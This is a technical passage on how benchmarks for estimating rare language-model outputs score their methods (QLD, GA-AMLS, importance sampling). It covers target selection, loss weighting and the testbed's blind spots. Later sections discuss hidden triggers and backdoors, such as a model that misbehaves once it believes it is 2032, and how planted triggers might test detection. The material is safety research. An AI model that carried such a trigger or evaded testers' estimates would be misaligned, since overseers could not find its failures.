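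The published scores come close to these predictions. Wu and Hilton's constant has average Itakura–Saito losses of 2.49, 2.59 and 2.62 on the one-, two- and four-layer models, and log-space squared errors of 6.47, 6.87 and 6.98. The first set is a little above the log-uniform figure and the second a little below it. The likely reason is that there are more rare tokens than common ones in the band. Parulekar and Liu report how many of their targets fall in each range of counts:

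| Reference count | Share of targets | Share if log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 22% | 15% |
| 20 to 49 | 12% | 10% |
| 50 to 199 | 16% | 15% |
| 200 to 1,999 | 23% | 25% |
| 2,000 or more | 26% | 34% |

If the targets have these shares and are spread evenly in log probability within each range, the constant should have an Itakura–Saito loss of 2.65 and a log-space squared error of 6.91. Both are within about 3% of the published averages over the three models. A surplus of rare targets widens the gap between the mean of ln p and the log of the mean of p, because the mean of p depends mostly on the common targets and so its log falls less.

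The constant's loss varies more between cells, from 1.91 to 2.99. Random sampling of the targets explains only part of this variation. If all 24 cells drew 256 targets from the same log-uniform pool, the constant's loss would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.12, and the highest and lowest cells would typically differ by about 0.45. The actual difference is 1.08, so the input distributions must differ in how their token probabilities are spread across the band.

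Dividing each loss by the constant's loss in the same cell removes much of this variation. On the four-layer model, the best method's loss is 0.99 on *english* and 1.17 on *colon*, but these are closer as shares of the constant's loss, at 37% and 40%. The division corrects only for the spread of the targets, so one cell can still be harder than another because of how the model produces the output.

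### What the constant stands for

ARC says the constant can also be read as the score of ordinary sampling, because the affine fit turns every estimate of zero into the same number, b.

This is nearly right, but ordinary sampling does hit about one target in twenty, mostly the common ones. The fit could give those targets a higher estimate than the rest, which would lower the loss for log-uniform targets from 2.38 to about 2.24. This gain of about 0.14 is small, but some methods beat the constant by less. QLD beats it by 0.05 on *hex*, 0.04 on *camel* and 0.11 on *icl* on the four-layer model. In those cases, it may have done no better than ordinary sampling with the same fit.

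The constant is even more informative where nobody has published it. Parulekar and Liu score raw estimates and list losses for four methods, without a constant for comparison. With α = 1.5 and γ = 0, and ignoring the small shift, an estimate wrong by a factor of m in either direction costs

2√m + 2/√m − 4.

A guess of 10^-7 for every target would never be off by more than a factor of 100. The worst possible loss would be 16.2. The average loss would be 4.6 for log-uniform targets and nearly the same for the real mix of targets.

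| Model | Guess of 10^-7 (calculated) | GA-AMLS | QLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | about 4.6 | 17.3 | 67.3 |
| Two layers | about 4.6 | 50.8 | 53.7 |
| Four layers | about 4.6 | 27.6 | 47.0 |

The lowest loss of any method in any cell is 6.24, for GA-AMLS on *colon* with the one-layer model. The pattern is the same at α = 2, where the score is almost the Itakura–Saito loss. Every method has a loss of at least 3.12 in every cell, while the best constant has a loss of at most 2.99 in Wu and Hilton's cells.

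So a fixed guess would have beaten all four methods on average, although most of them beat it once the affine fit has corrected their estimates. The guess does well because every target is known to lie inside the band, which a tester with an unknown failure would not know. But the comparison does show that some of the raw estimates have very large errors. GA-AMLS has a lower loss than QLD on all three models, but still a higher loss than the fixed guess.

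### Random and stratified draws

A random draw reproduces a cell's mix of rare and common tokens, so the average loss describes how a method does on a typical eligible token. That mix differs between cells. A stratified draw fixes it in advance. For example, the builder could split the band into four ranges, each spanning a factor of ten, and take 64 targets from each. This would bring the constant's loss close to 2.38 in every cell and make the raw losses easier to compare.

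There aren't always enough eligible tokens to choose 64 from each factor of ten in probability. *Hex* on the four-layer model has only 135 in total. A simpler remedy is to keep the random draw, average the losses within each factor of ten, and weight those averages equally. This needs no new model runs. It would also reduce the influence of targets with counts from 5 to 19, which have the noisiest references, by about a third.

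Either choice is somewhat arbitrary, since the tokens are stand-ins and nobody needs to know the average error over the rare tokens of a four-layer model. Equal weighting seems the better default for ranking estimators, because the average error then measures the same thing in every cell.

Stratifying matters more when there are few targets. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times per target to measure how much the estimates vary between runs. To limit computation, they used 24 targets in each of ten cells, stratified by reference probability. About one in six random draws of 24 targets from a log-uniform pool would leave at least one factor-of-ten probability range with two or fewer targets.

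They then added 24 targets from three cells where GA-AMLS often gave estimates that were far too low. They took the eight targets with the largest underestimates in each cell and ran both methods on them again. These targets are useful for checking whether a bad estimate was a fluke of one run, but not for ranking the two methods, since all of them were chosen because GA-AMLS had failed on them.

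## Grouping targets by difficulty

An average over all targets can hide that a method does well on some and badly on others. Splitting the targets into groups reveals this if the groups reflect something that makes estimation hard. Rarity is the natural one to try first, because the reference run has already measured it for every target.

### Rarity

Parulekar and Liu split the targets on each model into five groups by reference count, pooling the eight input distributions. They scored QLD and GA-AMLS in each group with the SPB loss (lower is better) at α = 1.5 and γ = 0, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates almost equally.

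| Model | Reference count | Targets | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 5 to 19 | 480 | 138.57 | 18.15 |
| One layer | 20 to 49 | 232 | 96.12 | 18.60 |
| One layer | 50 to 199 | 341 | 72.81 | 16.20 |
| One layer | 200 to 1,999 | 496 | 34.27 | 20.66 |
| One layer | 2,000 or more | 499 | 14.43 | 13.28 |
| Two layers | 5 to 19 | 413 | 108.00 | 18.49 |
| Two layers | 20 to 49 | 246 | 76.03 | 17.39 |
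| Two layers | 50 to 199 | 311 | 50.55 | 20.72 |
| Two layers | 200 to 1,999 | 465 | 36.08 | 28.36 |
| Two layers | 2,000 or more | 516 | 14.88 | 89.19 |
| Four layers | 5 to 19 | 417 | 95.33 | 18.62 |
| Four layers | 20 to 49 | 240 | 71.55 | 16.20 |
| Four layers | 50 to 199 | 325 | 44.66 | 12.31 |
| Four layers | 200 to 1,999 | 421 | 33.47 | 20.49 |
| Four layers | 2,000 or more | 524 | 9.92 | 30.71 |

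GA-AMLS has lower loss than QLD in 13 of the 15 groups. QLD has clearly lower loss in the other two, which are the most common targets on the two-layer and four-layer models.

For QLD, rarity is a good measure of difficulty. Its loss on the one-layer model falls steadily from 138.57 for the rarest targets to 14.43 for the most common. QLD would get a loss of 138.57 if every estimate were about 5,000 times too high, and 14.43 corresponds to a factor of about 80. GA-AMLS shows no such trend, with a loss between 13 and 21 on the one-layer model. On the other two models, it does worst on the most common targets, which should be the easiest.

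Part of this pattern comes from the loss function. The small shift ε limits the loss from an estimate of zero, and the limit is higher for more common targets. With the published shift of 3.5 × 10^-12, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 33 at a reference count of 5 and about 3,400 at the top of the band. A method that returned zero for every target with a count from 5 to 19 would have an average loss of about 49, which is lower than QLD's in that group on all three models. On the 516 most common targets of the two-layer model, about 27 estimates near zero would be enough to produce GA-AMLS's entire loss.

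Overestimates, by contrast, can be larger for rarer targets, because a probability can't exceed 1. QLD tends to overestimate, while GA-AMLS's worst errors are underestimates. QLD's overestimates can therefore be largest in the rarest group, and GA-AMLS's underestimates can be largest in the most common group.

### Moving the edges of the band

We can use these group results to calculate the losses for a different band. The table below gives the average loss per target when the testbed leaves out every target under a given count, with QLD first and GA-AMLS second in each pair.

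| Lowest count | Lowest probability | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 × 10^-9 | 67.3, 17.3 | 53.0, 39.8 | 47.1, 21.0 |
| 20 | 4.7 × 10^-9 | 45.5, 17.0 | 38.3, 45.5 | 33.8, 21.6 |
| 50 | 1.2 × 10^-8 | 36.7, 16.8 | 31.1, 50.8 | 26.6, 22.6 |
| 200 | 4.7 × 10^-8 | 24.3, 17.0 | 24.9, 60.4 | 20.4, 26.2 |

On the two larger models, GA-AMLS's average loss over all targets is well below its published average, which is 50.8 for the two-layer model and 27.6 for the four-layer model. The published averages weight each input distribution equally, while the averages here weight each target equally. *Hex* has fewer targets than the other distributions on those two models, so GA-AMLS's very high losses on it count for less here. On the two-layer model, the change in weighting alone turns a near tie in the published averages, 53.7 for QLD and 50.8 for GA-AMLS, into a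 clear lead for GA-AMLS.

On the two-layer model, GA-AMLS leads by 39.8 to 53.0 when all targets count. Raising the lower edge of the probability range to about 5 × 10^-9 puts QLD ahead by 38.3 to 45.5, and raising it to about 10^-8 widens QLD's lead. The ranking changes because the higher edge removes the targets on which QLD does worst, while both methods' estimates stay the same.

GA-AMLS keeps its lead on the other two models under both of Parulekar and Liu's filters, at counts of 20 and 50. But on the four-layer model its lead shrinks from 26 points to 4, and a lower edge of 200 would reverse it. Parulekar and Liu therefore claim only that GA-AMLS's advantage is concentrated among the rarest targets, not that it is better at every level of rarity.

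The band's upper edge matters just as much. If the band had stopped at a count of 2,000, or about 5 × 10^-7, GA-AMLS would have led on the two-layer model by 22.0 to 66.8. If each group were instead weighted by its width on a logarithmic scale, the two methods would almost tie, at 46.2 for QLD and 45.2 for GA-AMLS. The published data support three different conclusions about the two-layer model, depending on how much weight the rare targets get.

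The rarity premium γ is another way to set this weight. At γ = 1, a target with a count of 20 has a hundred times the weight of an otherwise similar target with a count of 2,000. At γ = 1 and γ = 2, the rarest remaining targets dominate the score after either filter, so GA-AMLS stays ahead of QLD.

### Separating rarity from noise

A filter on reference counts removes the targets with the noisiest reference probabilities, which are also the rarest targets. If the ranking changes after filtering, the cause could be either the reduced noise or the loss of the rarest targets.

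Rarity is the main cause in this case. When an estimate is far too high, noise in the reference raises the average SPB loss by about 7% if the reference is based on 5 expected hits, and by about 2% if it is based on 20. Noise therefore accounts for less than 10 points of QLD's loss of 108 in the rarest group on the two-layer model, where GA-AMLS leads by almost 90 points. GA-AMLS also does best on all three models in the group with counts from 50 to 199, which supports the same conclusion because the references there have standard errors of at most about 14%.

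To test this without running the model again, a builder could take targets with counts in the hundreds and keep each of their reference hits with probability 1/16. A target with 320 hits would then have about 20. The targets and estimates stay the same, so any change in the ranking must come from the noisier references.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* avoids the problem because its reference probabilities for single-token events are precise even near 10^-9. It uses ten such events for each factor of ten in probability. If an estimator does worse on the rarest of these events, noise in the reference probabilities is not a plausible explanation.

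Iterative Unalignment estimates an event's probability by training a copy of the model to produce the event more often, sampling from the copy and reweighting the results. With 128 samples per estimate, its error was about the same at every level of rarity. For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, 95% of its estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the reference value.

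### Choosing targets by their past errors

Another way to find hard targets is to pick those on which a method has already failed. Parulekar and Liu's repeat runs include 240 stratified targets and a stress set of the 24 targets that GA-AMLS underestimated most severely. The stratified targets come from all eight distributions on the two-layer model and from *hex* on the other two models. The stress set has eight targets each from *hex* on the two-layer model, *hex* on the four-layer model, and *english* on the two-layer model.

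Choosing targets by past errors can produce regression to the mean. A very large error often occurs because the target is hard for the method and the run was also unlucky. On a new run the target is still hard, but the bad luck usually doesn't repeat, so the errors tend to shrink even if the method hasn't improved. A researcher who changes a setting and reruns an estimator on its worst failures could easily mistake the smaller errors for progress.

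How much the errors shrink on a new run depends on how much of their variation is due to luck. Suppose a target's error is four orders of magnitude worse than average, and the effects of luck and of the target's difficulty are both roughly normally distributed. If luck accounted for half the variance, the error on a new run would be two orders of magnitude closer to the average. Here the variation between runs accounts for at most 1.2% of the variance in any cell, so the expected change is less than 0.05 orders of magnitude and the stress set's failures are almost entirely repeatable.

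Every run uses the same reference probability, so if it is too high, all five estimates will look too low. This effect is small compared with errors of several orders of magnitude. The methods also reuse one stored set of 65,536 activations per cell. If all five runs used the same set, an error caused by an unusual set would repeat in each run, and the estimated share of the error due to luck would be too low.

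The stress set still can't be used to rank the two methods, because it contains only targets on which GA-AMLS failed. A fairer set would include the worst targets for each method, or consist of targets chosen by a property unrelated to either method's results.

### Events with similar probabilities but different structures

The structure of the event is one such property. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* reports how many samples the method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference. The figures below are for ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small and do not account for training the copy.

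| Event | Probability | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity score above 0.999 | 8.6 × 10^-5 | 64 |
| "the", "was" and "village" in any order | 8.1 × 10^-5 | 640 |
| "the", "was" and "village" in that order | 5.8 × 10^-6 | 512 |
| "the", "was" and "connect" in any order | 3.7 × 10^-6 | 4,096 |
| "the", "was" and "connect" in that order | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 1,152 |
| One given token (average of ten events) | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 349 |

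The first two events are about equally rare, but one needs ten times as many samples as the other. The single-token events are the rarest in the table but among the easiest. Grouping all the events by probability would put the hardest ones in the middle.

Token order affects difficulty because importance sampling can fail when the trained copy misses some of the ways an event can happen. Three tokens can appear in six orders, and the copy must produce all of them in roughly the right proportions. If it concentrates on one order, the others rarely appear in the sample, but each one that does gets a very large weight. Fixing the order reduces the number of ways the event can happen, so there are fewer for the copy to miss.

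An event can even become harder to estimate when it becomes more common. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained a copy to produce the token "connect" and used it on five related events. The error was lowest for "connect" alone and rose when they also accepted other tokens, although this made the event more likely. The copy had learned to produce only one of the ways the wider event could happen.

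Rarity may also predict difficulty for one method but not another. The same researchers tried the random-walk sampler of Dorman and colleagues on five single-token events, with probabilities from 6 × 10^-4 to 1.4 × 10^-8. It found only the two most common events. Iterative Unalignment's trained copies produced each event in at least 17% of samples, and the share was lowest for the second most common event.

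### Single tokens and combinations of tokens

All targets in Wu and Hilton's testbed are single output tokens, but the inputs that produce them can differ in structure. For some targets, certain input tokens each raise the target's logit on their own, while for others only a combination of tokens does.

This can matter more than rarity. Suppose, for example, that the last two positions of the input each contain one of 1,000 equally likely tokens. If a model outputs "yes" whenever the two tokens match, the probability of "yes" is one in 1,000. If it outputs "leaf" only when both tokens are "tree", the probability of "leaf" is one in a million.

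"Leaf" should still be easier for ITGIS, as long as each "tree" raises the logit separately. ITGIS can make "tree" more likely at both positions until most samples produce the target. For "yes", no token helps on average, because any given token matches the other position only once in 1,000 draws. ITGIS would therefore leave the input distribution almost unchanged. If it drifted towards one matching pair, it would cover only a thousandth of the event. MHIS works with complete inputs, so it can move from one matching pair to another, although it may have to pass through inputs that don't match.

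The results on the two-layer model are consistent with a difference of this kind. On *hex*, Wu and Hilton report an Itakura–Saito loss of 1.50 for MHIS and 2.67 for ITGIS, which makes ITGIS only slightly better than the constant, at 2.88. On *spanish*, the loss is 2.31 for MHIS and 1.10 for ITGIS. The model and the probability band are the same, so rarity alone can't explain why the better method changes. But these losses are averages over whole cells, so they don't show which individual targets depend on combinations.

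A builder who saved the inputs behind the reference hits could check whether individual tokens are enough to produce a target or whether the combination matters. For each target, the builder would make new inputs by taking the token at each position from a different saved input. Individual tokens are enough if these mixed inputs often produce the target, and the combination matters if they almost never do. This test requires no estimator, so it doesn't favor any of the methods being compared. It would work poorly for targets with only five or ten hits, since there would be too few inputs to mix.

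### How evenly QLD can split the event

QLD gets its advantage from combining parts of different activations, and the size of this advantage depends on the target. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two independent numbers, a and b, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. They stand for the part of the activation along QLD's chosen direction and the remainder. The model outputs the target when

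αa + √(1 − α²) b > 10.

The sum on the left has a standard normal distribution for every α from 0 to 1, so changing α changes how much each number contributes to the sum without changing the target's probability p.

The number of samples QLD needs follows from a short calculation. Among n draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest is about √(2 ln n). QLD can combine the largest a with the largest b, which gives a sum of about (α + √(1 − α²)) × √(2 ln n). Setting this equal to 10 and using the approximation p ≈ exp(−10²/2) gives

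n ≈ p^(−1/(α + √(1 − α²))²).

If only one of the numbers matters, this is p^-1, the same as for ordinary sampling. If they contribute equally, it falls to p^-1/2. If one has twice the weight of the other, it is p^-5/9. For probabilities in the testbed's band, the formula gives these sample counts:

| Contribution of the two parts | p = 10^-6 | p = 10^-8 | p = 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one matters | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
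| One has twice the weight | 2,200 | 28,000 | 100,000 |
| Equal | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32,000 |

By this formula, QLD's 65,536 samples are enough for a target with a probability of 10^-9 and an equal split, but not for a target with a probability of 10^-6 that depends on only one part. With a two-to-one split, they are enough at 10^-8 but not at 10^-9.

A target can also be hard for QLD because the two parts aren't independent. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples than usual, its results improved but levelled off before matching the importance sampling methods. They attribute the remaining error to the assumption of independence, since more samples would eventually make up for an uneven split. Grouping targets by how evenly they split would explain only some of QLD's failures.

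### The shape of the tail

GA-AMLS depends on a different assumption because it fits a Student-t distribution to the activations. The distribution's degrees of freedom control how heavy its tails are, meaning how much probability lies far from the centre. Fewer degrees of freedom give heavier tails, and as the number grows, the distribution approaches the normal distribution, whose tails are very thin.

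Parulekar and Liu tested four settings on 12 targets from each of three distributions on the two-layer model, with one run per target. They counted an estimate as a collapse if it was at most a thousandth of the reference probability. The middle column below, which isn't from their paper, gives the chance that a single coordinate of the fitted distribution exceeds 10.

| Degrees of freedom | Chance of a value above 10 | Collapses on *hex* |
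|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^-3 | 0% |
| 5 (used in the main tests) | 8.5 × 10^-5 | 8% |
| 10 | 7.9 × 10^-7 | 50% |
| Normal distribution | 7.6 × 10^-24 | 92% |

The number of collapses on *hex* rises from 0 to 11 of the 12 targets. The targets and their reference probabilities are the same in every row, so the difference comes from the assumed tail. The assumed tail made little difference on *colon* and *english*. *Hex* targets seem to require activations that a thin-tailed distribution almost never produces.

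The default setting treats the coordinates of the activation as independent. When Parulekar and Liu replaced it with a version in which extreme values tend to occur together, the share of collapses on *hex* fell from 8% to 0%. That change comes from one target, so it is weak evidence on its own. The difference between 8% and 92%, however, is far too large for one or two unusual targets to explain.

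Tail shape is harder to use for grouping than rarity, because it depends on how well a given method's assumption fits a given target. A builder could measure how much farther from the centre the activations behind the reference hits lie than ordinary activations do, and group together the targets that need the most extreme activations. The builder could compute this measure before anyone runs GA-AMLS, but it is little help in predicting whether MHIS will find the right inputs.

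### Fixing the groups in advance

Targets can be grouped in many ways, so a researcher who chooses a grouping after seeing the results can nearly always find one that favors a new method. If two methods are equally good and their results in five groups are independent, the new one has a 97% chance of leading in at least one group. The choice can matter even when the differences between methods are not due to chance. On the two-layer model, moving one edge of the band changes which method wins.

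A builder should therefore set the limits for reasons unrelated to the estimators' scores. For example, a minimum count of 20 or 50 reduces the noise in the references, whichever method benefits. The builder could also choose the groups using the four development distributions and then apply them unchanged to the other four.

An even simpler safeguard for rarity is to plot each method's average loss for every possible lower edge instead of choosing one. On the two-layer model, the lines for QLD and GA-AMLS would cross between counts of 5 and 20, and readers could see how much the ranking depends on the rarest targets.

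## Why brute-force checking leaves out the hardest events

Builders find all their targets by random sampling, however they group them. A token can enter Wu and Hilton's testbed only if at least five of the 2^32 random inputs produced it. An event that can't be found this way has no reference probability, so nobody can score an estimate of it.

Yet such events are the main reason for wanting methods like QLD. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the target. This is at least as hard as the search in adversarial training, where developers look for inputs that make a model fail and then train on them. Wu and Hilton introduced activation extrapolation in the hope that it would work even when this search is too hard. The testbed can't show whether it does for events that 4.3 billion random inputs would miss.

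### Hard to find but easy to estimate

Wu and Hilton's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Computing a hash takes almost no time, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a given hash. Importance sampling would therefore return zero for any particular hash. Treating the output as random immediately gives its probability as 2^-256, or about 8.6 × 10^-78.

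No amount of sampling could confirm that number, but sampling can confirm the corresponding number for an easier version, such as the first few bits of the hash all being zero. The best known way to find such an input is still to try inputs one after another, so gradients don't help.

| Bits that must be zero | Probability | Expected hits in 2^32 inputs | Chance of a hit in 2^16 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
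| 20 | 9.5 × 10^-7 | 4,096 | 1 in 16 |
| 27 | 7.5 × 10^-9 | 32 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 40 | 9.1 × 10^-13 | 0.004 | 1 in 17 million |

The 27-bit event would fall well within the testbed's probability band, and the reference run would measure it to within about 18%. But a method limited to 65,536 model calls would almost never find an example of it. So brute-force checking leaves out only the events that would also defeat a search 65,536 times larger than the method's.

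Looking at the model's internals wouldn't be enough to solve even the 27-bit version. Suppose the final activation contains each bit as +1 for a zero and −1 for a one, and the model outputs the target when the sum of the 27 numbers is above 26. QLD would use that sum as its direction, so the remainder would have no effect and the estimate would nearly always be zero. A normal distribution fitted to the sum gives 2.8 × 10^-7, which is 38 times too high. Only an estimator that treated the 27 bits as separate coin flips would get the right answer.

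### Hidden triggers

In AI safety, this problem arises when a model misbehaves only in response to a particular signal. In his 2025 talk, Hilton describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could give the model newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model might notice that other details don't fit, such as the name of the president.

Hilton proposes randomizing the details that the tester can't get right. Most of the resulting articles would be unconvincing, but a few might have the right combination. The estimator would then look inside the model for mechanisms that could cause misbehavior. It might find that three neurons each respond to a different detail, and that the model would misbehave if all three fired together. It wouldn't need an input that makes all three fire.

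If three neurons each fired on one input in 10,000, independently of one another, the probability of all three firing together would be 10^-12. A reference run would need about 5 trillion inputs to produce five hits on average, over 1,000 times as many as Wu and Hilton used for each cell.

Some triggers are too well hidden even for this approach. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who has critiqued its plans for low probability estimation, repeats an example from ARC's founder, Paul Christiano. In it, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A random 1,024-bit number has about a 10^-308 chance of being one of those factors. Even a perfect estimate of that probability would be too small to use in training. Matolcsi says ARC acknowledges the problem, but he knows of no proposed solution.

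### How hard the testbed's targets are to find

Search is still hard in the testbed. Importance sampling has about 2^16 model calls to find what the reference run found with 2^32, and it often fails.

Parulekar and Liu's scores give a rough idea of how often estimates are at or near zero. On the four-layer model, MHIS has an SPB loss of 1,167 on *camel* and ITGIS has one of 1,520 on *hex*, compared with 91 and 46 for QLD. An estimate of zero has a loss of at most about 3,400, so if underestimates cause the high averages, at least a third of the *camel* targets and 45% of the *hex* targets must have estimates at or near zero. Overestimates are an unlikely cause, since a typical one would have to be more than 300,000 times too high.

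A target can also be hard to find without any cryptography. Suppose a model outputs "tree" only when its input ends in one particular pair of tokens, and each position has 10,000 equally likely tokens. The probability is 10^-8, well inside the band. If neither token raises the logit on its own, a search has no partial progress to guide it and would almost never find the pair in 65,536 tries. Some of the targets with estimates of zero may be like this, but nobody has checked.

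Winning on this testbed is difficult because importance sampling must find rare inputs with a small budget, and enough different kinds of them to give a reasonable estimate. A win is therefore good evidence about outputs that a trained model produces by accident on a few random inputs in a billion, but weak evidence about triggers that someone has hidden on purpose or that a model has an incentive to hide. A trigger in the band is at most as hard to guess as a 30-bit password, while a real secret might have 128 bits.

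### What the single-token restriction does for QLD

Among the testbed's other restrictions, independent input tokens help search by importance sampling, while limiting the event to one output token at temperature 0 mainly helps the methods that use activations.

QLD counts the synthetic activations on which the target's logit is higher than every other token's. Each logit is a linear function of the final activation, so each comparison with another token divides the activation space in two with a flat boundary. The activations that pass every comparison form a convex region, so a straight line between any two of them stays inside the region.

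This makes the counting fast. For a given remainder, a line along QLD's chosen direction enters and leaves the region at most once. The parts that produce the target therefore lie in a single interval, and QLD can find its two ends by solving linear inequalities. It sorts the 65,536 parts once, then looks up each end in about 16 steps. That takes around 2 million steps for all the remainders, instead of 4.3 billion separate checks.

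QLD also relies on convexity to choose its direction, which points to the activation nearest the average that still produces the target. The algorithm starts from some point and repeatedly moves it to the nearest place that passes a comparison the point had failed. If the region is convex, this reliably leads to an activation that passes every comparison.

QLD can't handle outputs longer than one token. To produce a second token, the model has to run again with the first one added to its input, but QLD's synthetic activations don't correspond to any input. Wu and Hilton suggest that an event such as "the model writes buggy code" could be formally defined by asking GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs, but the activations that lead to a yes have no simple shape that QLD could use.

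Importance sampling adapts more easily because it needs only a way to check whether the event happened, something to guide the search, and the probabilities for reweighting. Angell and colleagues used it on answers many tokens long. A testbed with natural prompts and long outputs would therefore remove both the independent tokens that ITGIS uses and the event that QLD can count.

### Whether the result counts against ARC's approach

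Hilton concedes that search-based methods currently work better, but argues that they can't be enough in the end, because a hash function or a hidden trigger would defeat them. A method that analyzes the model's internals could in principle detect the branch that leads to the bad behavior, and developers could then remove it.

He also admits that the distinction between the two kinds of method is blurry. Importance sampling uses gradients, which come from inside the model, while QLD looks only at the final layer. It is clearer to separate methods by whether they need to find examples of the event, as the method of Liu and colleagues shows. Their method generates text from the original model and uses internal representations to decide which partial texts to continue, giving more samples to those that seem likely to end in the rare event. It makes good use of the internals, but it still has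 to generate the event to count it.

QLD and GA-AMLS avoid that requirement, but Parulekar and Liu point out that the extreme activations GA-AMLS finds may not correspond to any real sequence of tokens. In that case, if GA-AMLS indicated a hidden trigger, a tester would have no example to confirm it.

Matolcsi calls Wu and Hilton's paper a negative result for ARC's methods because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than importance sampling. He worries more that the general problem is "extremely hard, potentially impossible". He asks how anyone could estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". The model could reach that ending through a huge number of different stories, each unlikely in its own way.

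He also doubts that a model's internals contain enough information. Suppose a model fails when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the three rates gives a probability of 8 × 10^-12. If the three properties always occur together, the true probability is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation is a fact about people's prompts, so studying the model may not reveal it.

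This second objection applies to estimates for real use. It is weaker when a tester builds the input distribution, as Hilton proposes, because the tester then decides how the details are correlated. Matolcsi thinks simpler versions of this idea could be useful for training, though he expects it to be very hard to describe a distribution whose samples all look realistic.

On the first objection, Matolcsi is right about QLD. It lost on events that both kinds of method could attempt, and more samples didn't close the gap. The missing events don't excuse that loss, because if a method is unreliable when we can check its answers, we don't yet have reason to trust it when we can't. But the testbed contains no known example of a hidden trigger, so the result is little evidence about whether a better method could detect one, and ARC's case for using internals still rests on theory.

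### Planting events with known probabilities

One way to include such events is to plant them, because a builder who designs the trigger can calculate its probability without sampling.

Product distributions make an event's probability easy to calculate because each token is drawn independently. Suppose the model outputs "tree" exactly when three positions each contain a token from a secret list. If each list has a total probability of one in 1,000, the event has a probability of 10^-9. If each has a total probability of one in a million, the event's probability is 10^-18. Eric Neyman uses three independent one-in-a-million conditions to explain ARC's approach in *ARC progress update* (2025). Ordinary sampling would need about 10^18 samples to see such an event once, but someone who knew the structure could measure each condition separately with about a million samples.

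The trigger would also have to be one that a search can't find piece by piece. If each secret token raised the logit of "tree" a little, ITGIS could find the lists one token at a time. The model should respond only to the full combination, or to a hash of the input.

The builder could write the weights by hand and prove that no other input produces the target. That would make the reference exact, but a hand-built circuit might look nothing like what training produces. A hash would be especially artificial, because SHA-256 has 64 rounds of computation and a four-layer transformer is almost certainly too shallow to compute it.

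Training the trigger into an ordinary model would be more realistic, but the probability of the target output would be less certain. The builder could insert the trigger into many inputs and measure how often the model outputs "tree". If it did so 98% of the time, a trigger with a probability of 10^-9 would contribute 9.8 × 10^-10 to the total. But the model might also output "tree" without the trigger. Even if it never did so on 2^32 inputs, the 95% upper bound on the probability of its doing so would be about 7 × 10^-10. That is nearly as large as the trigger's contribution, and far larger than the contribution of a trigger with a probability of 10^-18.

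Hilton says that a backdoor may be impossible to detect efficiently from the weights alone, so an estimator may need "advice" that points it out. But the advice could contain the answer. Neyman discusses this problem in ARC's theoretical work, where the solution is to make the estimator answer a randomly chosen question about the model. A testbed could similarly fix the advice first and then draw the target or the input distribution at random.

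Mathematical problems offer other events with known probabilities, though examples of these events aren't necessarily hard to find. One problem that ARC has studied is how often a random direction makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with every vector in a given set. If the vectors are all perpendicular, the probability is 2^-k for k vectors, or 7.9 × 10^-31 for 100 vectors. Random sampling would almost never find such a direction, but adding the vectors together gives one. Anyone who wants to test estimators on events whose examples are hard to find has to check that no such shortcut exists.

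### Rare events in random networks

ARC's most direct test of estimation without sampling uses networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed function to each number. The inputs are lists of independent, normally distributed numbers. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who built the main testbed.)

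For the rare-event test, the networks had four hidden layers with 256 units each. The researchers replaced the last layer's usual activation function with a threshold that gives 1 if a unit's input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. A unit's average output is then the probability that its input exceeds 3. This probability varies across random units, so a single threshold produces events of many rarities. The researchers sorted these events into seven probability ranges, each spanning a factor of ten, and used 205 random seeds in total.

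Cumulant propagation summarizes how the values in each layer are distributed and calculates how the next layer changes that summary, without running the network on any input. The version in this test tracks means, covariances and third-order cumulants. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided a distribution is and are zero for a normal distribution, so they capture part of what a normal fit would miss in the tail.

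The method used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. With that many samples, ordinary sampling is useless for probabilities far below 1.8 × 10^-4. The method's error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it was more accurate than every alternative down to about 2 × 10^-8. For small enough probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero. Fitting a normal distribution to the samples, much as GLD does, was less accurate than the method. Estimating the third-order cumulants from samples was more accurate than fitting a normal distribution, but less accurate than calculating them from the weights.

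ARC had hoped for this kind of result from QLD, but the study has the same selection effect. Wilson Wu and colleagues took their reference values from 2^34 random inputs, four times as many as the main testbed used per cell, so these events also had to be ones that random sampling could find. They also didn't compare their method with importance sampling, which would probably have been a strong competitor because the inputs are continuous and gradients should lead quickly to values above the threshold.

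The setting is also far from realistic, since it has no tokens, text or training. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method starts from a normal approximation and tracks only the simplest departures from it. In a trained network, a few specific, more complicated departures can matter much more, and the estimator would need advice about which ones to track. ARC hopes to update this advice at every step of training.

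A hidden trigger that fires on one input in a billion would be an extreme case. It would barely change the means, covariances or third-order cumulants, so the version of the estimator that did well on random networks would probably miss it.

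## What scoring only inside the band rewards

Anyone designing an estimator for Wu and Hilton's testbed knows that every target's reference probability lies between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Someone testing a real model for an unknown failure doesn't know the range, and the probability could be 10^-6, 10^-30 or zero. An estimator can therefore do well on the testbed and still be badly wrong about most of the events a user might ask about.

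### The forecaster's dilemma

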